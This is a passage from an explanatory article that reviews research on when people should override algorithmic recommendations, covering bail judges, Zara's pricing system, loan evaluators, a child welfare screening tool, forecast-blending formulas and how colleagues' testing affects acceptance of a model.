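The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups were also similar in age, politics and years of experience, but the successful judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Counting overrides would not have identified the successful judges, whereas in the hiring study a high exception rate was a warning sign. An employer that ranks its staff by how often they follow the system could end up restraining the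 people who overrule it well.

The better judges made good use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also reacted more to dramatic news. After hearing a case in which someone had committed a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants, although the crime was almost irrelevant to the risk these other defendants posed.

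### What draws people away from good recommendations

The judges who reacted to a violent case were paying attention to the wrong thing, and the clothing chain Zara had a less dramatic version of this problem. In a 2008 pilot, a system that recommended prices for Zara's end-of-season sales raised sales revenue by almost 6%. But when Zara extended the system to more countries in 2010, managers often ignored it. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied seven sales campaigns to find out why.

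Zara's managers kept watching how fast their stock was running out, as they always had. The system aimed to maximize revenue, which can mean leaving some clothes unsold. If a shop can sell 60 coats at €60 or 100 coats at €30, the higher price brings in €3,600 and the lower one €3,000, but a manager who wants to clear stock will prefer the lower price. In countries where Zara owned the stores, each extra week that stock was expected to last made managers 2.3% more likely to depart from the recommendation, and made their departures 10.8% larger. They also departed from it more when they had more prices to set. Franchise managers, if anything, did the opposite and relied more on the system.

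According to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*, managers who departed from the algorithm's recommendations more often earned less revenue. This is only a correlation, and the causation could partly run the other way, since a manager whose clothes are not selling has both low revenue and a strong urge to cut prices.

Zara then showed managers the revenue measure that the system was designed to maximize, which had no clear effect on adherence. It later added a reference point so that managers could tell whether their figure was good or bad. With both in place, franchise managers' adherence rose by 9.5 percentage points from 46.4%. Because the revenue measure was already on the screen, it is unclear whether the reference point would have worked alone. The result is still useful to people designing such systems, because adherence rose without any explanation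 of how the model reached its prices.

Pressure from other people can also lead to bad overrides. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*, Jen Choi and co-authors describe a car-parts retailer whose managers overruled its stocking model in 48% of decisions. The researchers judged that in 38% of all decisions, managers had overruled the model when they probably should not have, so only about one override in five was justified. Managers made some of the bad overrides as a favour to customers. The company supplied both its own stores and independent ones. According to the managers, the independent owners seemed more careful with their cash and saw the model as a way to sell them more parts. When managers overruled the model, they reduced the stock 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left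 out parts that would have sold.

Public pressure can make people follow an algorithm more often without improving their decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow the algorithm when it recommended detaining a high-risk defendant. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon after the vote, and misconduct hardly changed. Following an algorithm more often therefore doesn't reliably lead to better decisions, even when the algorithm is better than most of the people using it.

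### How much did people understand?

Most of these studies measured how overrides affected profits, job tenure or misconduct, but not how well people understood the model they overruled. They therefore support the finding at Tapestry that overruling a model can make results worse, but provide little evidence about whether a feeling of understanding was the cause.

There is little evidence on how understanding an algorithm affects whether people overrule it, and the findings at two companies suggest different explanations. Zalando's managers told researchers that they distrusted the pricing algorithm partly because they couldn't see how it worked, and Huelden and colleagues suspect that this led to some of the overrides. Interviews at Tapestry suggest that staff interfered because they could see too much of how the system worked. Both explanations may be right for their own company. People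 can overrule a model because they don't understand it or because they think they can easily improve on it, and interviews at a company with only one system can't show what staff would have done with another.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. A company would explain the model to a randomly chosen half of its managers, then block a random half of the overrides that each group proposed. Comparing the number of proposals in the two groups would show whether the explanation made managers override the model more often. Comparing the results of honoured and blocked overrides in each group would show whether it made their overrides better or worse. An explanation that led to more overrides could still be worth giving if the extra ones were good.

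### People and AI together

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. People who worked with AI did better than people alone, but on average the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

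Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved so much since then that the averages are now mainly of historical interest. The finding that results depend on whether the person or the AI is better should last longer, though it becomes more complicated in a real job. The car-parts merchants were better than the tool on new products and worse on old ones, and they handled both kinds in the same week. A single overall comparison of the merchants with the tool would have favoured the tool and missed the 23% gain.

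Later field experiments have found more cases in which people and algorithms do better together. Besides the merchants who corrected forecasts, loan evaluators working with an algorithm did better than either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. Even where people add little, letting them decide is not always expensive. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a study by Bianchi and Brière of investors whose automated adviser suggested when to rebalance their savings. The investors were free to ignore the advice, and this freedom cost them very little compared with what they would have earned if the software had acted on its own.

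## When is it right to overrule a model, and what knowledge helps?

An override is good if making it in every similar case would improve results on average. A single outcome is weak evidence of this, because someone who ignores a sound forecast on a hunch will sometimes get lucky. It is better to judge an override by what information the person had that the model lacked, and by how far they changed the forecast because of it.

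### How much weight a person's forecast deserves

Suppose a model and a person forecast the same quantity, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Call the standard deviation of the model's errors a and that of the person's errors h, so that a bigger number means a less accurate forecaster. Call the correlation between their errors r. It is 0 when their mistakes are unrelated and close to 1 when they nearly always go wrong together. The most accurate blend of the two forecasts gives the model this weight, and the person the rest:

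weight on the model = (h² − r·a·h) / (a² + h² − 2·r·a·h)

Bates and Granger introduced this rule in 1969. It comes from writing out the variance of the blend's error for any weight w on the model, and then finding the w that makes it smallest:

variance = w²a² + (1 − w)²h² + 2w(1 − w)·r·a·h

Take a model whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 units and a person whose errors have one of 20:

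| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the model | Error of the best blend | Error of a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 9.7 | 12.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 13.2 |

Combining a model's forecast with that of a person half as accurate can still reduce the model's error from 10 to 8.9 if their errors are unrelated. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the person's forecast adds nothing. In general, the person's forecast deserves some weight only if r, the correlation between the errors, is smaller than a/h, the model's typical error divided by the person's, which is 0.5 here. The less accurate the person is, the lower that correlation has to be for their forecast to help.

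A plain average does worse than the model alone in every row. Someone who moved only a third of the way towards the model, as participants in advice experiments typically do, would have an error of 13.7 even if their mistakes were unrelated to the model's. That is much better than the 20 they would manage alone, so they could reasonably feel they had used the model well, although copying it would have given a smaller error.

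Overrating one's own accuracy has the same effect. If the person in the example believed their error was 10 when it was really 20, the formula would give a plain average. In a study of fact-checking, Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people responded too little to an AI's confident predictions, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information and less because they distrusted the AI.

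In practice, an analyst has to estimate a, h and r from past forecasts. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) notes that the supposedly optimal weights perform poorly in real applications, and that researchers have repeatedly found simple combinations beating sophisticated ones, which economists call the forecast combination puzzle. But a retailer doesn't need to get the weight exactly right. When the two forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, any weight on the model between 0.6 and 1 beats the model alone. A plain average falls outside that range only because the model is twice as accurate as the other forecaster, and it is a much safer choice when the two are about equally good.

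### A second opinion or new information

The correlation depends mostly on where the person's forecast comes from. Suppose the model's error of 10 has two independent sources. Events the model doesn't know about, such as a street closure, move sales by a standard deviation of 8 units, and chance moves them by a standard deviation of 6. The squares of independent standard deviations add up, so the total is √(8² + 6²) = 10.

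One allocator looks at the same sales figures as the model and knows nothing about coming events. This allocator's forecast, like the model's, misses the events and the chance variation, but it also has extra error because people weigh figures inconsistently. If that extra error is about 17 units, the allocator's total error is 20 units, and its correlation with the model's error is 0.5. The best weight on the allocator's forecast was zero because it is the model's forecast with noise added.

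A second allocator knows about the events, adds their effect to the model's forecast, and changes nothing else. This cuts the error from 10 to 6. The remaining error is chance variation, which nobody could have predicted.

The second allocator could also waste most of this advantage. Suppose they make their own complete forecast, which includes the events but handles the sales figures so badly that its error is 20. If they blend it with the model's forecast, giving the model's the best possible weight of about 0.85, the error is 9.5, hardly better than the model's 10. The private information gets a weight of only 0.15 because it is combined with a poor reading of the sales figures.

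Private information is rarely exact. If the allocator's estimates of the events' effects are off by 8 units, adding them in full replaces one error with another of the same size, and the total error stays at 10. Adding half of each estimate reduces it to about 8.2. An allocator who has only heard a rumor about a street closure should therefore change the forecast, but by less than the rumor suggests.

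### Why people blend when they should adjust

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) proposed that people, like the second allocator, tend to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weights every time, whether or not they know anything useful about the case. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

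Suppose the algorithm predicts sales of 100 umbrellas at each of two stores, and a manager always settles halfway between the algorithm's forecast and their own. At the first store, the manager has no special knowledge, guesses 120 and settles on 110, when it would have been better to stay at 100. At the second, a school has just told the manager that it will buy 40 umbrellas on top of normal sales. The manager's own forecast is 140, but going halfway lowers it to 120. No single weight would have been right for both stores, because the manager gave the algorithm too little weight at the first and too much at the second.

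In the researchers' first experiment, online participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They took a weighted average of their own predictions and the algorithm's, which increased their prediction error by 20–61%. In the second, participants learned which inputs the algorithm used, which the researchers call feature transparency. This reduced error by 25%, even when the algorithm was a black box. Someone who sees the list of inputs can tell which of their own facts the algorithm has already taken into account. In a third experiment, the researchers steered participants away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. This reduced error by 34%.

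To justify overruling a model, a fact it leaves out must also matter to the outcome. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues, one model used two facts about each apartment and ignored six others. People were right not to depart further from that model to account for the other six, since those facts added almost no information about the price of an ordinary apartment.

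Some researchers have tried to have software do the blending instead of people. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a method by Flicker in which managers forecast demand and software sets the order. The method corrects the biases in the managers' forecasts, converts the forecasts into a range of likely demand, and uses that range to calculate how much to order. In eight experiments, some of which gave people their private information as images or sounds, its orders were better than both the managers' own and purely algorithmic ones. The car-parts merchants who corrected forecasts divided the work with software in the same way.

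The algorithm's designer can also plan for what the person knows. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* describes a company that has data on job applicants and a manager who learns other things by interviewing them. The decision that looks best on the company's data is often not the best one to recommend, because the manager may follow the recommendation even when the interview has given good reason not to. The paper therefore allows the algorithm to make no recommendation in some cases, leaving the manager to decide unaided. In its hiring experiment, the most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when they were unsure. People who used it did better than people alone and better than the best any algorithm could do alone. The paper cites a review of 53 earlier studies, only 16 of which found that people with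 an algorithm's help outperformed both.

### When loan evaluators disagreed with an algorithm

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which human evaluators and algorithms assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether the evaluators had limited or rich information about applicants, and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. In all four combinations, evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than either did alone.

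Lu attributes the improvement to a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes, in an interview with Arizona State University, *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Showing evaluators the rationale did not make them disagree much more often, but it made their overrides more selective and more effective. This is nearly the opposite of the forecasting and bread shop experiments, where explanations led people to use a good algorithm less.

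The rationale helped mainly by showing evaluators when the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together, which the researchers call self-contradiction. An algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a long record of repaid loans among its main reasons. Evaluators were more likely to disagree in such cases, and more likely to be right when they did. But when evaluators simply judged applications differently from the algorithm, they disagreed with it more but did not improve the results, and too much disagreement made decisions worse.

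A surprising recommendation shows only that the person and the algorithm disagree, and the less accurate of the two is usually the one who is wrong. If the algorithm's own reasons contradict each other, that is evidence against the algorithm itself. People who learn to look for these contradictions and tolerate recommendations that merely surprise them will make fewer and better overrides.

With the overrides, evaluators also rejected fewer applicants who would have repaid, and did not approve significantly more who would default. Being more generous to all applicants would have led to more defaults, so this supports Lu's view that the gain came from correcting individual cases.

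W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025) reports a very similar experiment by Lu and Zhang at a Chinese microlending platform. Some evaluators saw 12 facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 70, including shopping habits, phone use and how often the person visited places such as malls and hospitals. With the larger set, the default rate was 10.6% when people decided alone, 5.2% when the AI decided alone, and 3.1% when people also saw the AI's decision and an explanation of it. With only 12 facts, seeing the AI's decision and explanation lowered the default rate by 2.5 percentage points compared with people deciding alone.

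A lender can also reduce its default rate by approving fewer people, so these figures are weaker evidence than the fall in wrongful rejections. The two studies also share researchers and have nearly identical designs, so it is unwise to count them as independent confirmation of each other. Even so, the evaluators' second look tended to reduce one bias in the AI, which had treated online gaming as a key sign of creditworthiness and so favoured men, who play more. Evaluators who could see that gaming had driven a decision could ask whether it had much to do with repaying a loan.

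Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied private information more directly, using the records of a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers decided on applications after seeing an AI's recommendation. Officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's contribution, when they collected and used more soft information, meaning impressions and circumstances that are hard to put into a database. They added less when they were averse to algorithms, were mentally tired, or had interests that conflicted with the company's. These are correlations, and officers who gather more soft information may be better at the job in other ways. Still, the results fit the idea that officers add value by gathering information the AI lacks.

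### Catching scores that were wrong

A child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an unplanned test of whether people notice a model's mistakes. Callers report possible abuse or neglect, and hotline workers decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave the workers a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, using hundreds of items from public records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again. Workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip an investigation when the predicted risk of removal was among the highest.

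The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so a family with a history of contact with the authorities could look as if it had none. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

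Workers' decisions followed the correct scores, which they never saw, more closely than the displayed ones. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and for 15% of the rest.

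Workers were worse at noticing scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool had placed in its most urgent category, which need a supervisor's approval to drop, and still investigated 57% of those it had placed there by mistake. The gap between correct and mistaken flags must be wider than nine points, because the 66% includes both. Some of the mistakenly flagged reports may have deserved investigation for other reasons, since a caller can describe something alarming about a family with an unremarkable record.

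Workers may instead have resisted the bad scores because they paid little attention to any scores, but the tool did change their behavior. Among reports that should have had the urgent flag, they investigated about the same share whatever score the screen displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Yet after the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of these high-risk reports, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%. Some of that increase probably came from the need for a supervisor's approval, but workers also investigated fewer low-risk reports, where no such rule applied.

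The workers did this without any explanation of the scores and without knowing that anything was broken. De-Arteaga and her co-authors credit the workers' access to the call and to the original records, where the family's history was still correct. The workers had also learned to read those records before the tool existed, so new staff who have only worked with a score might not do as well. Because the study examined past decisions, it could not test which of these advantages mattered.

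Most of the records were the same information that the model was supposed to use. An allocator who rereads the sales figures behind a working model will mostly repeat its mistakes, as the first allocator did. But when a fault feeds the model false figures, a person reading the true figures would not share its errors. The correlation between the person's errors and the model's falls, and rereading, which is usually a waste of time, becomes valuable. Nobody can tell in advance when this will happen, which is a reason to let people keep looking at the original information even if they seldom learn anything from it.

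### Why an overrider may never learn who was right

*Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) shows mathematically why even someone who keeps an open mind can fail to learn from experience how much weight a model deserves. The paper considers a person, such as a doctor deciding on biopsies, who gets advice from a machine and wants to know whether it is better than they are. The doctor learns whether the machine was right only if they do the biopsy, because otherwise there is no result to compare with its advice.

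Suppose 10 of every 100 patients have the disease (the numbers are invented). A good machine detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 10% of the healthy. A bad one detects 70% and wrongly flags 20%. The doctor has the good machine but doesn't know that it is the good one, and at first follows its advice.

The machine flags 18 patients, of whom 9 are sick and 9 are healthy. Each sick patient it flags multiplies the odds that the doctor has the good machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29. Each false alarm multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. After 18 biopsies, the odds have fallen to about a fiftieth of what they were, because the doctor has seen every false alarm but none of the 81 healthy patients the machine correctly cleared. If the doctor had learned the truth about all 100 patients, including the one sick patient the machine missed, the odds would have risen 87-fold.

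A real doctor would start overruling the machine long before the odds fell that far. The doctor then biopsies some patients whom the machine had cleared, and many of them turn out to be healthy, so the doctor's trust recovers. The doctor follows the machine again, sees more false alarms, and loses trust again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle can continue forever. With these invented figures, this happens whenever about 23% of patients or fewer have the disease. If the disease is more common than that, the doctor eventually learns that the machine is good.

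A doctor with the bad machine may come to trust it permanently if more than about 44% of patients are sick. When a disease is common, most of the patients the machine flags turn out to have it, and the doctor never sees the sick patients it misses.

People who keep overruling a good machine may therefore have no dislike of machines, as ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* points out. Their work may hide the evidence that the machine is good. But the proof is about a hypothetical doctor, and real doctors have other ways to learn how good the machine is. Missed patients often come back with symptoms. Even without a biopsy, a careful doctor could also learn from noticing that the machine flags 18 patients in 100 when a bad one would flag 25, which the hypothetical doctor ignores.

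Some overrides are harder to learn from than others. A loan officer who approves someone the algorithm would have rejected will find out whether that person repays, but an officer who rejects someone the algorithm would have approved never finds out, and can make the same mistake for years. Sales forecasts are easier to check, except when a store runs out of stock. Where feedback is missing, an employer has to create it, for example by following up a random sample of cases where nobody acted.

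### What a model covers and how it works

A model's scope covers what information it uses, what data it learned from, and which situations it suits. Its mechanics are how it turns that information into a recommendation. An allocator who knows the scope of Tapestry's simple model, which uses only three weeks of sales, knows enough to raise the shipment for Mother's Day. Overconfident troubleshooting begins when someone who also knows the mechanics, in this case the weight on each week, replaces a figure that looks odd and recalculates the forecast.

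Knowing a model's scope may be more useful than knowing its mechanics, because a person improves a forecast by adding what the model lacks, and a description of its scope helps them recognise what that is. Knowing the mechanics mostly helps people redo what the model has already done. The best evidence comes from the experiments on naive advice weighting, in which a list of the model's inputs improved people's predictions even when the calculation stayed hidden. The results for the car-parts merchants are also consistent with this, since their overrides helped on new products, where the tool had little history to learn from. In two of the apartment experiments, people who could see the exact value the model put on a bathroom were worse at correcting its price for the apartment with three bathrooms.

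None of these studies directly compared people given a list of a model's inputs with people given its full calculation. The evidence that knowing a model's scope helps more than knowing its mechanics is therefore indirect. There is evidence that knowing the scope helps, while the evidence on mechanics is much more mixed.

The loan experiment also shows that seeing some of a model's reasoning can improve overrides. The evaluators saw the reasons for a decision about one applicant, whose file they could check, which is very different from learning a formula and then guessing what shoppers will do next week. Still, a rule of showing only the inputs would have prevented some of that lender's best corrections.

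A description of a model's scope can also mislead people if it is wrong. Suppose Allegheny County had told its hotline workers that the score already took a family's history into account. This would have been true of the design and usually true in practice. But a worker who believed it and tried not to count the history twice would have had less reason to open the records and find what the score had missed.

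## Do people accept a model more readily when colleagues have tested it?

They probably do, though most of the evidence is about human involvement in general, with little about respected colleagues. At Tapestry, allocators knew that some of their peers had helped develop and test the black box, and according to Brown, this made them less uncertain about it. DeStefano and colleagues use the term "social proofing the algorithm" for including respected colleagues in building and testing a model, which makes others more willing to accept it. The name comes from social proof, the tendency to look at what other people do when a situation is unclear and assume that they know more about it.

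### Why uncertainty makes colleagues' opinions matter

An allocator who receives a surprising recommendation has to act before the sales come in. Even afterwards, one good or bad week is weak evidence about the model, because sales vary so much by chance. A colleague who has already worked with the model can offer an opinion straight away.

*Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022) describes social psychology research showing that whether people learn from others or rely on themselves depends partly on how similar the others seem, for instance in professional background. People are also thought to rely on others more when they are uncertain or when a mistake would have serious consequences. DeStefano and colleagues draw on both ideas to suggest that allocators reduced their uncertainty by using the opinions of people with the same knowledge and experience. A fellow allocator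 knows what usually goes wrong when a store gets too few handbags, even if a data scientist could describe the model's average error more precisely.

The researchers also make a stronger claim, that colleagues' involvement helped because the black box's workings were hidden. An allocator who doubted the black box had no calculation to check, so colleagues' opinions were the best guide left. If this is right, telling allocators that colleagues had tested the moving average would have made little difference, because the allocators would have gone on troubleshooting it.

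Tapestry tried only two of the four possible combinations, so its results can't confirm this. The table gives invented acceptance rates for four explanations:

| What affects acceptance | Workings visible, no colleagues involved | Workings visible, colleagues involved | Workings hidden, no colleagues involved | Workings hidden, colleagues involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only colleagues | 50% | 70% | 50% | 70% |
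| Only hidden workings | 50% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Each adds something | 50% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Both are necessary | 50% | 50% | 50% | 70% |

Tapestry's simple model corresponds to the first column of figures and its black box to the last, and those two columns are the same in every row. The researchers based their claim about the combination on interviews, but the allocators had used only these two models, so they had little basis for judging whether both conditions were necessary.

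### How colleagues took part at Weave

Narayanan and colleagues describe such involvement at Weave in more detail. Developers there also replaced a weighted moving average with a machine-learning model. The two cases are so alike that Weave should not count as independent confirmation.

The head of Weave's ten allocators told them all to make time for interviews with the developers. The allocators complained about inaccurate sales forecasts, asked how the project was going and made specific suggestions about the tool. When the developers proposed a new forecasting model, the allocators and their supervisor enthusiastically approved. A small group of allocators tried a prototype in the summer of 2021, and it seemed to improve their decisions. All the allocators had the tool by early 2022, and they adopted it quickly.

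The same developers had much less success with a tool for scheduling staff in the company's stores. They managed to speak to only five of the nine store managers they had picked, and then followed the finance team's wish for tighter control of payroll costs. The finance team encouraged the launch, but store managers largely ignored the tool, and one developer later asked, "Do they even trust us?" A trial in 20 stores found no effect on revenue or costs.

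The forecasting and scheduling tools differed in more than whether users' own colleagues or another department approved of them. The forecasting tool addressed something the allocators had complained about, whereas the developers of the scheduling tool had doubts about it. The allocators also kept their familiar screen and saw better forecasts on it. The comparison is a good argument for asking users what they need before building anything, but it is much weaker evidence that a colleague's approval would win people over to a tool they would otherwise reject.

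### Evidence from drivers, price estimates and investors

Colleagues can also make people less willing to follow an algorithm. In *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers*, Liu et al. (2023) found that drivers were less likely to follow a system's advice on where to go when it contradicted their own experience or other drivers' actions. The researchers call the influence of other drivers "herding".

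Other drivers may know something that the system doesn't. If many of them head for a stadium that the system has ignored, a match may have finished early. But joining them isn't obviously wise, because they all compete for the same passengers. Drivers in the same area could also see the same fans leaving and make the same choice without copying anyone, which might be hard to distinguish from herding in a platform's records.

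A driver who ignores the advice may not be making a mistake. Liu and colleagues note that algorithms designed to benefit a whole system can conflict with the interests of the people who use them. A platform may want to spread its drivers across a city, while each driver wants to go where the fares are. The study is therefore better evidence that peers affect whether drivers follow the advice than that drivers lose money by listening to their peers.

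The drivers were responding to what their peers were doing at the time, whereas Tapestry's allocators knew about something their peers had done earlier. The two influences could conflict if allocators learn that colleagues helped build a model but then see them overruling it every week. In that case, the allocators will probably give more weight to what they see.

Greiner and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing the effect of a model's origins. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarizes their large experiment, in which people estimated Airbnb rental prices, some with an algorithm's advice and some without. Participants trusted the algorithm more and used its advice more when the researchers described it as incorporating human expertise. At Tapestry, by contrast, the model that colleagues had worked on also used more data and gave different advice.

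The description had an especially strong effect on people with fixed pay. Those who were paid for accuracy or competed for a prize relied on the algorithm more anyway. Reassurance may matter most to people who have little reason to think hard about the advice. If so, it might matter less to allocators, whose decisions have real consequences for their employer. But a respected colleague is more persuasive than anonymous experts, so the effect at a company could just as easily be larger.

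The same introduction describes a field experiment by Yang and colleagues (2025) with customers of a financial advisory service. Customers trusted AI-based advice more, and were more likely to take it, when a human adviser was involved. The difference was greatest for riskier investments, which fits the idea that people rely on others more when they are uncertain. The adviser's involvement did not make the advice worse, but the effect was not explained by customers believing that the adviser had improved it. The researchers conclude that the adviser made the advice more emotionally appealing. Customers ended up better off because the advice was good.

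A company can also involve each worker directly. The introduction cites a 2021 study by Kawaguchi, in which a retail algorithm incorporated workers' own forecasts, among the evidence that people are less averse to algorithms when they have more control. There are other reasons why this might work. Suppose a worker expects to sell 20 units and the algorithm alone would forecast 10. If the algorithm gives the worker's forecast a weight of 0.3, it recommends 13:

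(0.3 × 20) + (0.7 × 10) = 13

The worker now has to change their forecast by 7 units instead of 10 to accept the recommendation, and may accept it simply because the change is smaller. The forecast may also contain private information that improves the recommendation. Neither effect depends on what colleagues think.

### What if colleagues vouch for a bad model?

If people follow advice because a human was involved, and not because they think it is better, they might follow bad advice just as readily. Accepting Tapestry's black box more often helped because the model was good, but the same methods could have led people to accept a bad one.

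How much a colleague's approval should count depends on whether the colleague would have rejected a bad model:

odds that the model is good, after approval = odds before × (chance of approving a good model / chance of approving a bad model)

Suppose an allocator thinks a new model is equally likely to be good or bad. One colleague has compared its forecasts with last year's sales, and would approve 90% of good models and 30% of bad ones. That colleague's approval multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the chance that the model is good from 50% to 75%. Another colleague went to two meetings and liked the developers, and would approve 95% of good models and 90% of bad ones. This approval raises the chance to only about 51%. (All these figures are invented.)

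In either case, a manager could truthfully tell staff that a colleague had helped to test the model. Staff who hear only this can't tell how much it is worth, and if they respect both colleagues equally, they may be equally reassured.

Approval from more colleagues doesn't necessarily add evidence that a model works. If five colleagues each ran a separate check as good as the first, and their errors were unrelated, their approval would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243. If all five watched the same demonstration and relied on the same check, their approval would multiply the odds by only 3. Allocators who adopt a model because others have adopted it likewise make it look more popular without adding evidence that it works.

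DeStefano and colleagues think peers are persuasive because they have the same knowledge and experience as the people they persuade. This also makes them likely to miss the same faults. If two allocators have never thought about how returned goods affect sales figures, one's approval of the model does little to protect the other. A store manager or a database engineer might be a less persuasive tester but find more errors.

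Companies may also choose testers who are too easily pleased. Weave's developers decided that they could stop interviewing all ten allocators and concentrate on those who seemed articulate and interested in supporting the project. This was a sensible way to learn how allocators worked, because their accounts agreed, but choosing testers this way would favour people who already wanted the project to succeed. The allocators' supervisor also backed the project, which can make criticism awkward.

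Colleagues' involvement could even discourage justified overrides. An allocator may worry that overruling a model a friend helped to build would look like criticism of the friend. The allocator may then send the recommended 4 handbags for Mother's Day despite knowing that a different number would be better.

### Testing that finds errors

Testing is useful when it can change the model or how people use it. Even a sincere endorsement can't change either if it is given after the model is finished.

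In *The Algorithm and the Org Chart*, a 10-month ethnography (a study based on close observation of people at work), users of a new algorithm helped uncover a problem that had little to do with its calculations. Data scientists at an online retailer the study calls AlgoCo built the algorithm to help fashion buyers decide what clothing to stock. The company divided its buying into narrow segments, so one person might buy men's denim and another plus-size women's denim. The algorithm used past sales to recommend a set of styles that would best meet each buyer's performance targets.

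When buyers began to use the model, they saw that it recommended different styles for a whole team than for one buyer. The team-wide plans scored better. They included styles that neither of two buyers' jobs had covered, such as masculine clothes for female customers, and combined items that different buyers had chosen separately. The company then began to reconsider how it divided the work.

Comparing the algorithm's recommendations across several people's jobs revealed what it missed. A buyer asked only whether its advice about men's denim was sensible might well have said yes, and nobody would have noticed the omission. The study is weaker evidence about how much the wider plans would earn, because the algorithm itself measured which plans were better. AlgoCo's buyers may also have been more open to the algorithm than staff elsewhere would be, because the company employed more than 100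 data scientists and had successfully introduced many algorithms before. The study also cites earlier research in which workers undermined an algorithm to protect the existing arrangement.

Ordinary users can find more routine faults too. *Towards Value-Sensitive Learning Analytics Design* (2018) describes a system that recommended volunteer editors to the organizers of online projects. For six months, its developers sent weekly recommendations to pilot users and asked for feedback. They then rewrote the explanations and raised the standard for a recommendation. One algorithm, for example, now suggested only editors who had made at least five edits to related articles in the previous month. Organizers rated this rule-based algorithm higher than the three alternatives, but its average rating was only 3.24 out of 5. This score is more informative than a general statement that users took part,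 because it shows that they were free to give lukewarm ratings.

Hospitals have used similar methods. MIT Sloan describes research on two machine-learning tools that supported clinical decisions at Westchester Medical Center, where adoption depended on continuing dialogue between developers and users. Sara Singer, one of the researchers, told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the work showed user input improving the tools' design. This benefit differs from social proofing, because when a nurse gets a developer to fix a useless alert, the tool becomes better even for staff who never hear that a nurse was involved. Katherine Kellogg worked on both this research and the Tapestry paper.

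Even a careful tester can miss a fault if it is rare. Suppose a database error spoils the forecasts for 1 product in 100. Among Weave's 5,000 or so weekly products, that would mean about 50 bad forecasts. The chance that a tester comes across at least one of them is:

chance of seeing the fault = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

where n is the number of randomly chosen forecasts the tester checks. With 50 forecasts the chance is about 40%, and with 300 it is 95%. This assumes that the tester recognizes every bad forecast on sight. A tester who recognizes only half of them has a 78% chance of finding the fault in 300 forecasts. Choosing cases where trouble is likely, such as new products and holiday weeks, would improve these chances for faults that occur mainly in those cases.

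A company can measure how good its testers are by planting errors. It might take 300 past forecasts, replace some of the sales records behind them with zeros, and count how many of the spoiled forecasts the testers catch. If they catch very few, their approval of the rest is weak evidence that those forecasts are sound. The company should also write down what the testers found, including faults it decided not to fix. An allocator who knows only that colleagues tested the model won't know when to be careful, such as in holiday weeks if the test showed that its forecasts for them were usually too low.

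Testers also need to feel safe telling developers what they know. Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research in which experts held back their knowledge because they feared the technology would replace them. Weave's allocators cooperated willingly, apparently because they hoped for a better tool. By December 2023, the company employed about half as many allocators, and its executives seem to have decided that the new forecasts made the others unnecessary. After such cuts, staff might be much less helpful the next time developers ask for volunteers, and less impressed to hear that colleagues had taken part.

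### How an experiment could separate the two influences

To find out whether colleagues' involvement increases acceptance only when the model is a black box, a company would need to test all four combinations in the table of invented acceptance rates. It would use the same model throughout so that everybody gets the same recommendations, and the model would have to be simple enough to explain. The company would show a random half of the staff how the model works. It would also tell a random half, chosen separately, that respected colleagues had tested it.

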